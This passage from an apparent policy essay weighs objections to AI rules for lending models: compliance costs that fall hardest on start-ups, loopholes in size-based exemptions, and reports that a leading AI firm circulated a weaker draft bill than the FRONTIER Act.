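Another objection is that such rules protect established firms. If deposits, logs and reviewers cost $500,000 a year, a bank with $1 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it on them, while a start-up with $2 million would spend 25%. To address a similar worry, the original FRONTIER Act varied its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A size-based exemption for deployers would open a loophole,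 because a large bank could send its applications through a small company.

Which incumbents gain also depends on the rule. Frontier developers would lose sales, but lenders with good scorecards might gain, because the rule would keep out newcomers whose only advantage was a better opaque model.

Leading companies may also seek weak rules. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) says that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and warns that passing it could forestall stronger regulation. A government worried about start-ups could keep a strict rule and lower the cost of compliance, for example by giving every lender free software for recording and rerunning decisions.
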